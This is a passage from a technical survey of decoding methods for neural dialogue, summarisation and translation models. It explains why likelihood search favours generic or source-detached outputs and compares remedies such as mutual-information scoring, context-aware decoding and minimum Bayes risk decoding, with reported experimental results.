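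log P(y|x) = log P(y) + PMI(x, y)

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y|x) / P(y)]

The first part depends only on how common the output is. The second, pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more probable the source makes the output. PMI is zero if the source makes no difference, and negative if the source makes the output less likely. An output unrelated to the source should have a PMI of about zero, so it can score highest only if P(y) is high.

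Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a museum opens. These are invented figures for two possible replies:

| Reply | Probability for any message | Probability for this question | Log-likelihood | PMI | Log-likelihood minus half of log P(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.012 | −4.42 | 0.18 | −2.12 |
| "At ten, except on Mondays" | 0.000001 | 0.004 | −5.52 | 8.29 | 1.39 |

The question makes the specific reply 4,000 times as probable and "I don't know" only 1.2 times as probable. "I don't know" still has the higher likelihood because it was 10,000 times as common without the question. Subtracting half of log P(y) from each reply's log-likelihood reverses the ranking, as would any fraction between about 0.12 and 1.

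The equation holds for every output of every model, so it can't be evidence for anything by itself. The claim to test is that bad outputs score highest because their P(y) is high, and that reducing the weight of P(y) removes them.

### Generic replies in dialogue

Early neural chatbots gave the same few answers to almost everything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained recurrent networks on film subtitles and on Twitter conversations. When asked for its name, a model trained on subtitles assigned "I don't know" a higher average log-probability per token (−0.91) than "My name is Robert" (−1.55). The two replies are about equally long, so length bias doesn't explain the ranking. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for a single phrase. That phrase and three other stock phrases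 made up 32% of the ordinary model's replies.

Li and colleagues proposed two replacements for likelihood, with λ setting the strength of the correction:

log P(y|x) − λ log P(y)

(1 − λ) log P(y|x) + λ log P(x|y)

With exact probabilities, the two scores would rank replies identically. Bayes' theorem gives log P(y) = log P(y|x) + log P(x) − log P(x|y), and log P(x) is the same for every reply to a given message. In practice they differ, because the first uses a language model of replies and the second uses a reverse model that predicts the message from the reply. Li and colleagues trained all these models as usual and changed only the scoring at decoding time.

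The first objective penalises fluent text as well as stock phrases, since both have a high P(y). In theory, a λ below 1 should still keep out ungrammatical replies, because their P(y|x) is very low. Li and colleagues got some anyway, probably because both models estimate tiny probabilities poorly, so the ratio between two of them can be badly wrong. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, because these largely determine the rest of the reply and ungrammatical passages tended to come late in long replies. They also added a reward for length.

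The second objective needs a complete reply before it can compute P(x|y), so it can't guide the search token by token. Li and colleagues therefore used it to rerank a list:

1. Run beam search on ordinary likelihood with a beam of 200, up to a length of 20 tokens.
2. At each step, move the replies that have just ended to a separate list and refill the beam with unfinished ones. The list grows well beyond 200 replies.
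3. Use the reverse model to score how well each reply on the list predicts the message.
4. Combine the two scores with a length reward and return the best reply.

These are the results on Twitter. The last column divides the number of different word pairs in all the replies by the total number of words:

| Method | BLEU | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.107 |
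| Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.148 |
| Subtracting the language model | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Reranking with the reverse model | 5.22 | 0.270 |

Greedy search beat the wide beam on both measures, so here too, searching more thoroughly for a likelier reply made the output worse. On film dialogue, subtracting the language model's score worked best and raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74. Reranking helped less there because the candidate lists were full of stock replies.

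Crowdworkers also preferred the reranked Twitter replies to those from either ordinary search, by a small but statistically significant margin. But Li and colleagues had told them to prefer specific replies to generic ones, and the test set partly favoured interesting conversations, so the evaluation rewarded what the method was designed to produce.

A specific reply can still be irrelevant. For the message "I'm losing my grip", the ordinary model produced "I don't know what you are talking about" and the corrected one produced "I'm the only one in the world." With the new scoring, the third-highest-scoring answer to "How old are you?" was "Long."

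### Why dialogue is especially prone to stock replies

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, attribute the problem to the number of acceptable replies. A reply to "I would add Metropolis to the list" might be about the film's director, its artwork or the book it is based on, whereas two French translations of the sentence would barely differ. Because the probability is divided among many possible replies, each one gets only a small share. The words these replies have in common, mostly frequent ones, receive probability from all of them.

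To make this precise, Wu and colleagues split the training loss into choosing the words and ordering them. With S(y) for the set of words in the reply,

−log P(y|x) = −log P(S(y)|x) − log P(y|S(y), x)

They argue that the first part favours frequent words and that the second reduces to a language model that does not depend on the message. The derivation relies on rough assumptions, such as that a few universal replies have nearly all the probability among replies that use the same words, so it gives a reason to expect stock replies but does not prove that they must score highest. As a remedy, they propose a ranking loss that lowers the scores of irrelevant replies during training.

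In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) review three existing diagnoses of the problem: too little randomness in the model, the wrong objective, and too weak a signal from the input. They object that Li and colleagues' method needs a second model, a slow search with a beam of 200, and weights that don't come from the training data.

They themselves attribute this to overconfidence. For one example message, they plotted the model's probabilities at each step and found that the top token became more and more probable as the reply went on. They suggest countering this with label smoothing or a similar penalty, but didn't test either. One example is weak evidence, and label smoothing makes empty outputs more likely in translation.

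### Noisy-channel reranking

The reverse model also appears in an older approach called the noisy channel, which treats the source as a garbled version of the output and asks which output probably produced it. By Bayes' theorem, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) × P(y), so a noisy-channel system scores an output as

log P(x|y) + log P(y)

The reverse model measures how well the output accounts for the source, and the language model measures how good the output is as text. A system usually generates candidates with an ordinary model and then reranks them, as in Li and colleagues' second method. Developers often also add the ordinary model's score and tune the weights.

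This may look like the opposite of subtracting the language model, but the two belong to the same family. Rewriting Li and colleagues' objectives with Bayes' theorem, and leaving out terms that are the same for every output, gives

log P(x|y) + (1 − λ) log P(y)

Subtracting λ log P(y) from the log-likelihood is the same as running a noisy channel that gives the language model less weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the full noisy channel, while setting it to 1 removes the language model, so that only the fit to the source counts.

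With exact probabilities, the full noisy channel ranks outputs the same way likelihood does. In the museum example, "I don't know" still wins by three to one. The noisy channel can therefore help only when the models' probabilities are inexact. An ordinary model that has stopped using an unfamiliar source may give a fluent, unrelated sentence a high score. A reverse model has to predict every word of the source from that sentence, so it will probably give the sentence a low score. The language model can also learn from untranslated text, which is much easier to collect than sentence pairs.

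Reranking can't help if every candidate is unrelated to the source, as the film-dialogue results suggest. It may also fail to penalise copies of the source, because a reverse model that has also learned to copy can easily predict the source from them.

### Subtracting common text when the model is uncertain

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, propose that a model falls back on common text when it doesn't know how to continue. If that is right, the correction is needed only at those points. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

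H_t = −Σ_w P(w | y_<t, x) log P(w | y_<t, x)

Their search scores each token by its ordinary log-probability, but whenever H_t reaches a threshold, it subtracts λ log P(y_t | y_<t), computed with a separate language model.

They first checked the premise on 500 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported passages. On average, entropy was higher at the first token of an unsupported passage than at supported tokens (about 3.1 against 2.4 in one of their two models). Because this is only an average difference, high entropy is only a rough sign of unsupported text.

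The effect on the summaries was small. Applying the penalty at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference summary, by 3.1%, while applying it only under uncertainty lowered it by 1.0%. With a Transformer trained only on XSum, one automatic measure of factual accuracy rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and another fell from 0.221 to 0.193. With BART, which had much more prior training, neither changed by more than 0.005. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the measure that rose because its detector was trained on XSum, but they had no human ratings to confirm which measure was right.

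One of their own examples shows the risk. The article describes a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist. The Transformer's ordinary summary said that the driver had caused "the death of a man". The summary made with the penalty was less generic but wrong, because it said that the crash had "killed a couple".

P(y) may also be too broad a baseline, because a phrase can be rare in general but common in football reports. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each token's probability with its probability in texts on the same topic, and reports more faithful and relevant summaries on XSum.

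### Context-aware decoding

LLMs make a separate language model unnecessary, because the same model can run with and without the source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call this context-aware decoding. With x for the document and q for the question or instruction, the score of each next token is

(1 + α) log P(y_t | x, q, y_<t) − α log P(y_t | q, y_<t)

Dividing by 1 + α turns this into Li and colleagues' first objective, applied one token at a time, with λ = α / (1 + α). When α is 1, the objective subtracts half of the token's log-probability without the document, and when α is 0.5, it subtracts a third.

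The clearest test uses NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which another name replaces the correct answer. A model that follows the document should give the new name. LLaMA-30B did so for 9.6% of the questions with greedy search and 37.7% with context-aware decoding at an α of 1. Context-aware decoding also raised its accuracy on the original documents from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on these questions, lost 1.5 to 3 points on the original documents.

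In summarisation, Shi and colleagues used an α of 0.5 and compared the method with top-p sampling. LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. Some of this gain may be unrelated to common phrases. Multiplying the log-probabilities by 1 + α sharpens the distribution, much as lowering the temperature does, and less random sampling tends to introduce fewer unsupported details. Sharpening can't explain the NQ-Swap result, because it doesn't change which token greedy search picks.

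These experiments test whether a model follows the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. The answer "two" to the question of how many World Cups Argentina has won is wrong, but it is still relevant to the question.

### Comparing the source with a random one

Translation offers a more direct test on detached outputs. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, reason that a translation unrelated to its source should be about as probable for a different source. Their method pairs each source x with a random other sentence x′ and searches for the output with the highest value of

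Σ_t log [P(y_t | y_<t, x) − λ P(y_t | y_<t, x′)]

The random sentence is a crude approximation of the average over all sources that defines P(y). Using three random sentences instead of one made almost no difference.

The method subtracts probabilities, whereas the earlier ones subtract logarithms, so it avoids rewarding very unlikely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.00001 given the real source and 0.00000001 given the random one. PMI gives it a large bonus because the first probability is a thousand times the second. The difference between them is only about 0.00001, so this method keeps the token near the bottom of the ranking.

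Sennrich and colleagues set λ to 0.7. A token that is equally probable for both sources then keeps 30% of its probability, which lowers its log-probability by 1.2. A twenty-token output that ignores the source therefore loses 24. A correct translation of the same length loses only about 12 if half its tokens depend on the source and the other half follow from the prefix. It can then score higher than the unrelated output even if its ordinary log-probability is up to about 12 lower.

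They tested two multilingual models, M2M-100 and SMaLL-100, on 57 translation directions with a beam of 5. They counted outputs that scored below 10 on chrF2, a close relative of chrF++, and outputs that repeated a phrase too often:

| Model and method | chrF2 below 10 | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, ordinary search | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| M2M-100, random source subtracted | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| SMaLL-100, ordinary search | 5.6% | 5.9% |
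| SMaLL-100, random source subtracted | 2.5% | 2.0% |

This is the best evidence that the worst outputs get their scores from something other than the source. Most of the improvement came from language pairs with little training data. Between English and German or French, there were almost no such failures to remove, and M2M-100's average BLEU fell from 37.2 to 36.4.

Nobody checked by hand whether the very low-scoring outputs were unrelated to the source, and chrF2 can't distinguish unrelated outputs from translations into the wrong language. Sennrich and colleagues didn't vary the beam size, so it's unclear whether the method would prevent the extra unrelated outputs that wider beams produce.

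Common phrases do not explain outputs in the wrong language. With M2M-100, subtracting each token's probability given a random source increased the number of outputs in English from 260 to 375, out of about 57,700. An English translation of the right sentence depends heavily on the source, so it has a high PMI. To remove these outputs, Sennrich and colleagues also subtracted the token's probability when the model was told to translate into English or into the source language. This reduced the number of English outputs to 88 and the share of outputs with a chrF2 below 10 to 1.2%.

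Copies have a high PMI for the same reason, as does an unrelated sentence that a model has memorised as the translation of one particular source. Subtracting P(y) won't remove either, because the model has linked both to the source.

### When the common output is correct

A correct model must take P(y) into account. If people answer "I don't know" three times as often as they give the opening hours, a model that ranks that answer first has learned the data correctly. In translation, P(y) helps the model choose a natural wording when the source allows several. Removing P(y) from the score completely therefore creates a different problem.

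A garbled reply to the museum example, "At ten Monday excepting is", could have a P(y) of 10⁻¹² and a P(y|x) of 10⁻⁷. Its PMI would be 11.5, higher than the proper answer's 8.3, because the question makes its opening words much more likely. The proper answer scores highest only if λ is between about 0.12 and 0.77. Below that range "I don't know" scores highest, and above it the garbled reply does.

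Subtraction can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon both without a passage and with one that confirmed it. With context-aware decoding and two later versions of it, the answer changed to Richard Harris, the first actor. Gambon was already probable without the passage, so the subtraction penalised that answer.

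Tao and Agrawal therefore choose one of three modes at each token. If the distributions with and without the passage are similar and the model is confident without it, they ignore the passage. Otherwise, they decode normally with the passage if the model is confident with it, and subtract if it isn't. They found that subtraction was rarely needed.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the cost of subtraction across six models. Context-aware decoding removes the passage and also changes the instruction that refers to it. Their method makes two separate comparisons, one with a passage from another example and one with an instruction to ignore the passage. If ℓ is a token's log-probability with the full prompt, and ℓ_E and ℓ_D are its log-probabilities with the passage or the instruction replaced, the score is

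ℓ + γ_E (ℓ − ℓ_E) + γ_D (ℓ − ℓ_D)

Lee and colleagues set γ_E to 0.5 and γ_D to 1. The table gives average scores for answering questions from passages that contradict what the models have memorised and from ordinary ones:

| Method | Contradictory passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Random passage subtracted | 66.1 | 74.4 |
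| Opposite instruction subtracted | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Both subtracted separately | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Context-aware decoding helped most where the model's memory was misleading, but it did worse than plain sampling where that memory was right. At twice the chosen strength, it lost 7.7 points on ordinary passages.

The best correction strength also depends on the task. In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) compute the model's token scores for an empty prompt once, then subtract a share of them at every step, along with a penalty for repeated tokens. This adds about 1% to the running time, because the model doesn't have to run twice per step. Open-ended writing benefited from a strong correction, while factual questions needed a moderate one and mathematics a weak one.

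Ding and colleagues overstate their case when they call the subtracted score an exact stand-in for PMI, because a model with an empty prompt predicts how texts begin, not how common a word is in general. The repetition penalty also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the subtraction.

### Boosting and copying source words

A decoder can favour words that occur in the source instead of penalising common text. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus δ to the score of every token that occurs in the source before the model converts its scores into probabilities. This multiplies the token's odds against any token outside the source by e^δ, or about seven when δ is 2. Other versions increase the bonus when the source strongly affects the model's predictions, or give more of it to the words that seem most relevant.

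On XSum, the simple bonus raised Llama 3 8B's FactKB score to 66.3, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. It did worse on NQ-Swap, where the document contradicts the model's memorised answer. Llama 2 13B answered 26.0% of those questions correctly with the bonus and 44.9% with context-aware decoding. The bonus raises the score of every word in the document, including irrelevant ones, and does not specifically weaken the memorised answer.

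Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, let the model copy from legal documents. At each step, they look for places in the document where the network's internal state resembles its current one, and give probability to the tokens that follow those places. They then mix this copying distribution with the model's own:

P(y_t) = c_t P_model(y_t) + (1 − c_t) P_copy(y_t)

The weight c_t is e^(−h), smoothed over recent steps, where h is the model's entropy divided by its maximum possible value. The model mostly generates its own text when entropy is low and copies more as entropy rises.

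Santosh and colleagues compared the methods on five sets of legal tasks. For short answers about contracts, context-aware decoding raised Mistral-7B's automatic faithfulness score from 76.3 to 79.6. For long passages of legal analysis, it lowered faithfulness from 74.0 to 66.4 and coherence from 78.4 to 73.1. Copying raised these two scores to 79.5 and 90.6. A legal expert who rated answers to 25 questions about human rights judgments also found copying the most faithful method. An adaptive version of context-aware decoding did worse than ordinary decoding.

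Legal writing suits this method because it repeats exact wording. In translation, most correct output words don't occur in the source, so boosting or copying source tokens would mainly help with names and numbers. It could also make the model more likely to leave the rest untranslated.

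## The decision rule as the explanation

The corrected scores described so far still serve a search for the single highest-scoring output. Eikema and Aziz argue that this way of choosing is itself much of the problem. They distinguish the model, which gives every output a probability, from the decision rule, which picks one output from that distribution. Beam search approximates the rule "take the most probable output". Their argument against this rule has four steps:

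1. A source has many acceptable translations, so a model trained on human translations spreads its probability over a very large number of outputs.
2. Even the most probable output, the mode, therefore holds only a tiny share of the probability.
3. An output with so small a share can be quite unlike the rest. A model can have an empty mode and still produce translations of the right length on average.
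4. Faults in the mode, or in the beam search output that approximates it, are therefore not enough to show that the model or its training is to blame.

An empty output that outscores every real translation is still a model error, but it can be a very small one that becomes a visible failure only because the search looks for the mode. Whether a perfectly trained model would have a better mode is a separate question.

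### How widely the probability spreads

Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random samples for each source sentence from Transformers trained without label smoothing. The systems for German and English had learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs, while those for Nepali or Sinhala and English had far less data. The ranges cover both translation directions on standard test sets:

| Result from 1,000 samples | German and English | Nepali or Sinhala and English |
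|---|---|---|
| Average share of the probability covered | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences for which every sample was different | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences whose beam search output was among the samples | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

On sentences held out from the training data, the samples covered more of the probability, between 16.4% and 57.8% on average. The distribution therefore gets flatter as the text becomes less like the training data, and outputs unrelated to the input are also common on such text.

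When the distribution is flat, an unrelated sentence can easily be the most probable output. If 1,000 different samples together hold less than 1% of the probability, their average probability is below one in 100,000. A stock sentence with a probability of one in 10,000 would outrank most of them, although sampling would almost never produce it.

### How closely samples resemble human translations

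Eikema and Aziz compared random samples and beam search outputs with human references to test whether the distribution as a whole is sound. As described earlier, the samples had about the right length and were rarely empty. They also counted single words, adjacent word pairs, and ordered word pairs that could have other words between them. In most cases, the references matched the training data best, followed by the samples and then the beam search outputs.

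These statistics are good evidence about length and word choice, but they can't show whether the samples match their sources. Pairing each human reference with the wrong source would leave the set's lengths and word counts unchanged. A model could therefore pass all these tests and still produce many translations unrelated to their sources.

A single random sample is also a worse translation than the beam search output. The gap on the overlap measure METEOR ranged from almost nothing to 14.4 points. Eikema and Aziz reply that sampling is meant for inspecting the distribution, not as a decision rule. That is fair, but if the model had fully learned how people translate, its samples would be as good as human translations. Some of the gap could arise even then, because overlap measures favour typical wording. The rest must come from the probability the model gives to poor outputs, which a different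 decision rule doesn't remove.

### Choosing the output that agrees with the others

Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which looks for an output similar to the model's other likely outputs. The idea is older than neural translation. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) traces it to speech recognition in 2000 and to machine translation in 2004, where it helped most when several near-equivalent translations shared high probability. In the sampling version, the program draws N outputs y_1 to y_N from the model and returns the candidate h with the highest value of

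(1/N) Σ_j u(h, y_j)

The utility function u measures how similar two texts are. It can be any automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference, using the model's own samples as the references. The same samples are usually also the candidates.

Suppose a source sentence means "We found him" and the program has drawn one copy each of four outputs. The figures are invented. Any two of the three paraphrases have a similarity of 0.7, and each has a similarity of 0.05 to the unrelated sentence:

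| Output | Probability | Average similarity to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| "We found him" | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| "We have found him" | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| "We located him" | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| "Do not pass it" | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A search for the most probable output returns "Do not pass it". MBR returns one of the paraphrases, because each scores 0.7 against each of the other two and 0.05 against the unrelated sentence, for an average of (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.48. The formula also compares each output with itself, which raises all the averages but leaves the unrelated sentence last.

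The most-probable-output rule is a special case of MBR. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, a candidate's average score is how often it occurs among the samples, so with enough samples MBR returns the most probable text. Under this u, a correct paraphrase scores 0, the same as a sentence about something else.

Eikema and Aziz tried MBR with 30 samples, using METEOR both as the utility function and to evaluate the results. The last column shows the best of the 30 samples, which they could identify only by looking at the reference:

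| Test set | Beam search | One random sample | MBR | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 39.4 | 26.6 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 18.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

MBR was far better than a single sample, but it beat beam search only when translating into Nepali and Sinhala. Selecting for METEOR also gave MBR an advantage in the scores. The experiment shows that the samples contain usable information about good translations, but it does not establish whether MBR is the better method overall.

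### More samples instead of a wider beam

Eikema and Aziz's follow-up, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. Translation quality rose steadily, both on the measure that MBR was maximising and on BLEU. They conclude that MBR has no problem equivalent to the loss of quality caused by wide beams.

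The difference arises because a wider beam finds more extreme outputs, and one oddly probable sentence is enough to spoil the result. More samples instead give a more accurate average, in which a single odd sentence counts for little. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples used for comparison, so four times as many samples would halve it.

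The candidates can also come from beam search instead of random sampling. Eikema and Aziz ran a beam of 405 and used MBR to choose from the resulting list. For English to Romanian, this gave 21.9 BLEU, compared with 21.5 for ordinary beam search with a beam of 5. So a very wide beam can contain good translations, but finding them requires a criterion other than likelihood.

### Copies and unfamiliar text

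In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich tested whether MBR avoids particular failures of beam search. They expected it to help when a wrong output is probable but unlike the other probable outputs.

Copies of the source fit that description. Müller and Sennrich replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the training targets with copies, and MBR produced far fewer copies than beam search. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, MBR also translated much better, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic to German. Both methods used a model trained on the same data, so the decision rule accounts for the difference. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that developers can easily filter out copies, so the experiment matters more as a demonstration than as a practical remedy.

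To test performance on unfamiliar text, they trained a German–English system on medical documents and evaluated it on the same four other domains as Wang and Sennrich. MBR with 100 samples beat beam search with a beam of 5 in two of the four. It also produced fewer hallucinations than either beam search or single samples, and hallucinated samples were, on average, less similar to the other samples.

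This supports the decision-rule explanation, but the count is a weak measure of detached output. Müller and Sennrich counted a translation as a hallucination if its chrF2 score against the reference was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated English sentences of normal length usually share enough letters to score higher than that, so the count probably left out many fluent translations unrelated to the source. No human raters checked the outputs. Sennrich and colleagues later used a threshold of 0.1.

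On familiar text, MBR approached the quality of beam search as the number of samples grew but didn't exceed it. It also kept two of beam search's biases. The length of its outputs depended on the utility function, as these average lengths in tokens show:

| Method | Azerbaijani to English | German to French |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 15.5 | 20.2 |
| Random samples | 15.2 | 20.0 |
| Beam search, length-normalised | 14.5 | 19.6 |
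| MBR with BLEU | 14.4 | 19.6 |
| MBR with chrF, weighted towards precision | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| MBR with chrF, weighted towards recall | 15.9 | 20.9 |

Precision is the share of the output that matches the other text, which favours short, safe outputs. Recall is the share of the other text that the output covers, which favours long ones. Averaging the scores from both directions of comparison still produced outputs that were too short.

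The other bias is towards common words. MBR overused them and underused rare words, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few of the samples, so a candidate that contains it matches fewer of the others. Random sampling reproduced word frequencies best but gave the worst translations.

### Learned measures and their faults

These early experiments used measures that count matching words or characters. *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding* (2024) attributes MBR's renewed popularity to the use of random samples and of neural measures such as COMET as the utility function. Because neural measures compare meaning, correct paraphrases score higher against each other than they do under word or character matching.

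MBR then selects whatever the measure scores highly, even when the measure is wrong. In an example from Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, MBR with a character-matching measure chose a German translation containing "postponieren", an awkward borrowing from the English "postpone". The score on that measure rose, but the COMET score fell.

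They also tested the effect across a whole English–German test set, with 256 candidates from a small version of M2M-100. The changes are relative to a baseline without MBR:

| Measure used to choose | Change in that measure | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| chrF | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT, a neural measure | +7.4 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
| COMET | +8.0 | −0.5 | +8.0 |

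Soetedjo and colleagues call this overfitting and found it with every measure and every version of MBR they tried. The gain of 8 points overstates the improvement, but the translations probably did get better, because only BLEU fell when MBR selected for COMET, and the four other measures all rose. A fair evaluation needs a measure that was not used for the selection, and preferably human raters.

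Soetedjo and colleagues apply their remedy to the table of similarity scores, which has one row per candidate and one column per sample. They standardise the scores, use singular value decomposition to split the table into a sum of simple patterns, and keep only the strongest. This removes the weak patterns, which they regard as noise from the measure, before the program averages each row. They report better results on measures that MBR had not selected for, mainly with neural utility functions. The method probably wouldn't remove a detached sentence that occurs in many samples, since a large group of near-identical outputs forms a strong pattern.

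The direction of comparison also matters, because comparing text A with text B can give a different score from comparing B with A. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses both directions in the selection, with adjustable weights. Adding the reverse comparison lowered results with BLEU and chrF but raised them with BERTScore, another neural measure, so the best weights depend on the utility function.

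### Cost and speech recognition

MBR generates many outputs and compares them in pairs. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 100 samples need about 10,000. In Eikema and Aziz's follow-up, beam search translated an English–German test set in 194 seconds, while full MBR with 405 candidates took about 37,000 seconds, including both sampling and comparison.

They reduced this to about 8,800 seconds by first ranking the candidates with a crude word-overlap measure, then using the slower measure to compare only the best 50 with 100 samples. That is still 45 times as long as beam search takes. MBR also can't discard a bad translation halfway through, because the utility function needs complete texts.

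Speech recognition needs fewer samples because a recording allows less variation in wording. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On clean recordings of read English, Whisper's large model had an error rate of 3.6% with a beam of 20, 3.1% with MBR and four samples, and 2.9% with MBR and 64 samples. Jinnai suggests starting with a few samples and doubling the number until the chosen output stops changing.

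MBR did much worse on noisy recordings of meetings, where it raised the error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of these utterances were only a word or two long, such as "yeah" or "hmm". The utility function was BLEU, which gives no credit when one short word replaces another, so the candidates all scored equally badly and MBR had no basis for choosing between them.

### When unrelated outputs agree

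MBR avoids an output unrelated to the source only if that output is unlike most of the other samples. Müller and Sennrich likewise write that MBR can avoid hallucinations "if they are not common in a pool of samples". *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that MBR over texts can do no better than select the lowest-risk output that the model has generated, so if every sample is unrelated to the source, the result will be too.

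An unrelated sentence can win even when most of the samples are correct. Take the similarities from the worked example, but suppose that a share f of a large set of samples consists of one identical unrelated sentence. The rest are correct translations, all worded differently. The average similarities are then

unrelated sentence: f + 0.05(1 − f)

correct translation: 0.7(1 − f) + 0.05f

The unrelated sentence scores higher once f exceeds about 41%, because its copies match each other perfectly while the correct translations match each other only partly. If the correct translations vary more and their similarity is only 0.4, the threshold falls to about 27%. MBR therefore protects less well on unfamiliar text, where the model spreads its probability over more wordings. It is still much safer than searching for the mode, which returns the unrelated sentence as soon as it is more probable than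 any single correct translation.

Bad training data can produce this kind of agreement. In Raunak and colleagues' experiment with repeated wrong targets, most of the severely wrong outputs were exact copies of those targets. If the model gives one such sentence a high enough probability, many of the samples will be copies of it, and MBR will count those copies as support for it.

Whisper's stock phrases may be another case. When Whisper invented text for a recording without speech, Barański and colleagues found that 67% of the time it produced the same text for at least one other recording. This shows agreement between different recordings, whereas MBR depends on agreement between samples for the same recording. But Jinnai describes Whisper's probabilities on speech as sharply peaked. If they are also peaked on silence or noise, most samples for a silent clip will contain the same "thank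 you", and MBR will return it. Neither paper tested this, but Jinnai warns that MBR won't correct a bias throughout the model's distribution, such as a tendency towards short outputs.

MBR can thus separate two causes of a detached output. If the model's samples are mostly correct and MBR removes the error, the search for the most probable output caused it. If most of the samples are detached too, the model has learned something wrong or isn't using the source, and no rule based on agreement will recover the right answer.

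### Several kinds of acceptable answer

In open-ended tasks, correct outputs can differ widely. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps failing. The prompt asks the model to pick one format, either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement. Standard MBR selects a reply that mixes the two, because the mixture partly resembles the samples in each format.

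They built 3,000 sets of outputs that contained several kinds of reply, such as questions and statements, or lists and paragraphs. MBR's choice was the best reply of its own kind in only 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT. Changing the utility function so that it scores each output mainly against others of the same kind improved the choices, and raised the win rate against GPT-4o on one set of instructions by up to 13.7 percentage points. A mixed reply is still about the prompt, so this failure differs from producing text unrelated to the input. The problem is smaller in translation, because most translations of a sentence resemble each other.

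Other decision rules can also produce stock replies. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, generated tutoring responses and reviews of research papers while allowing for uncertainty about the right teaching strategy or review score. A rule that chose the output with the best worst case sometimes favoured generic text, which is never very wrong under any strategy. Averaging over the possible strategies or scores tended to work better.

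### Asking several models

Ordinary MBR relies on one model's distribution. Daheim, Meister and colleagues draw samples from several versions of the model and choose the output that agrees best with all the samples (*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, 2025). This could help with unfamiliar input if each version produces different unrelated text, since those outputs would then no longer agree with one another.

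The versions can come from separate training runs or from a single run that also estimates how far each of the network's weights could change without harm. With four models and ten samples each, pooling all the samples and comparing every pair takes 1,600 comparisons. Comparing each candidate only with samples from the same model takes 400.

The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma model and kept the number of comparisons equal. For English to German, using four versions of the model from a single run raised BLEU from 19.7 to 20.9. A measure of how closely the translation's meaning matches the source rose from 83.5 to 84.0. On XSum summaries, an ordinary model with standard MBR scored 27.5 on an automatic check of factual accuracy, and only one of the four multi-model variants scored higher, at 32.9.

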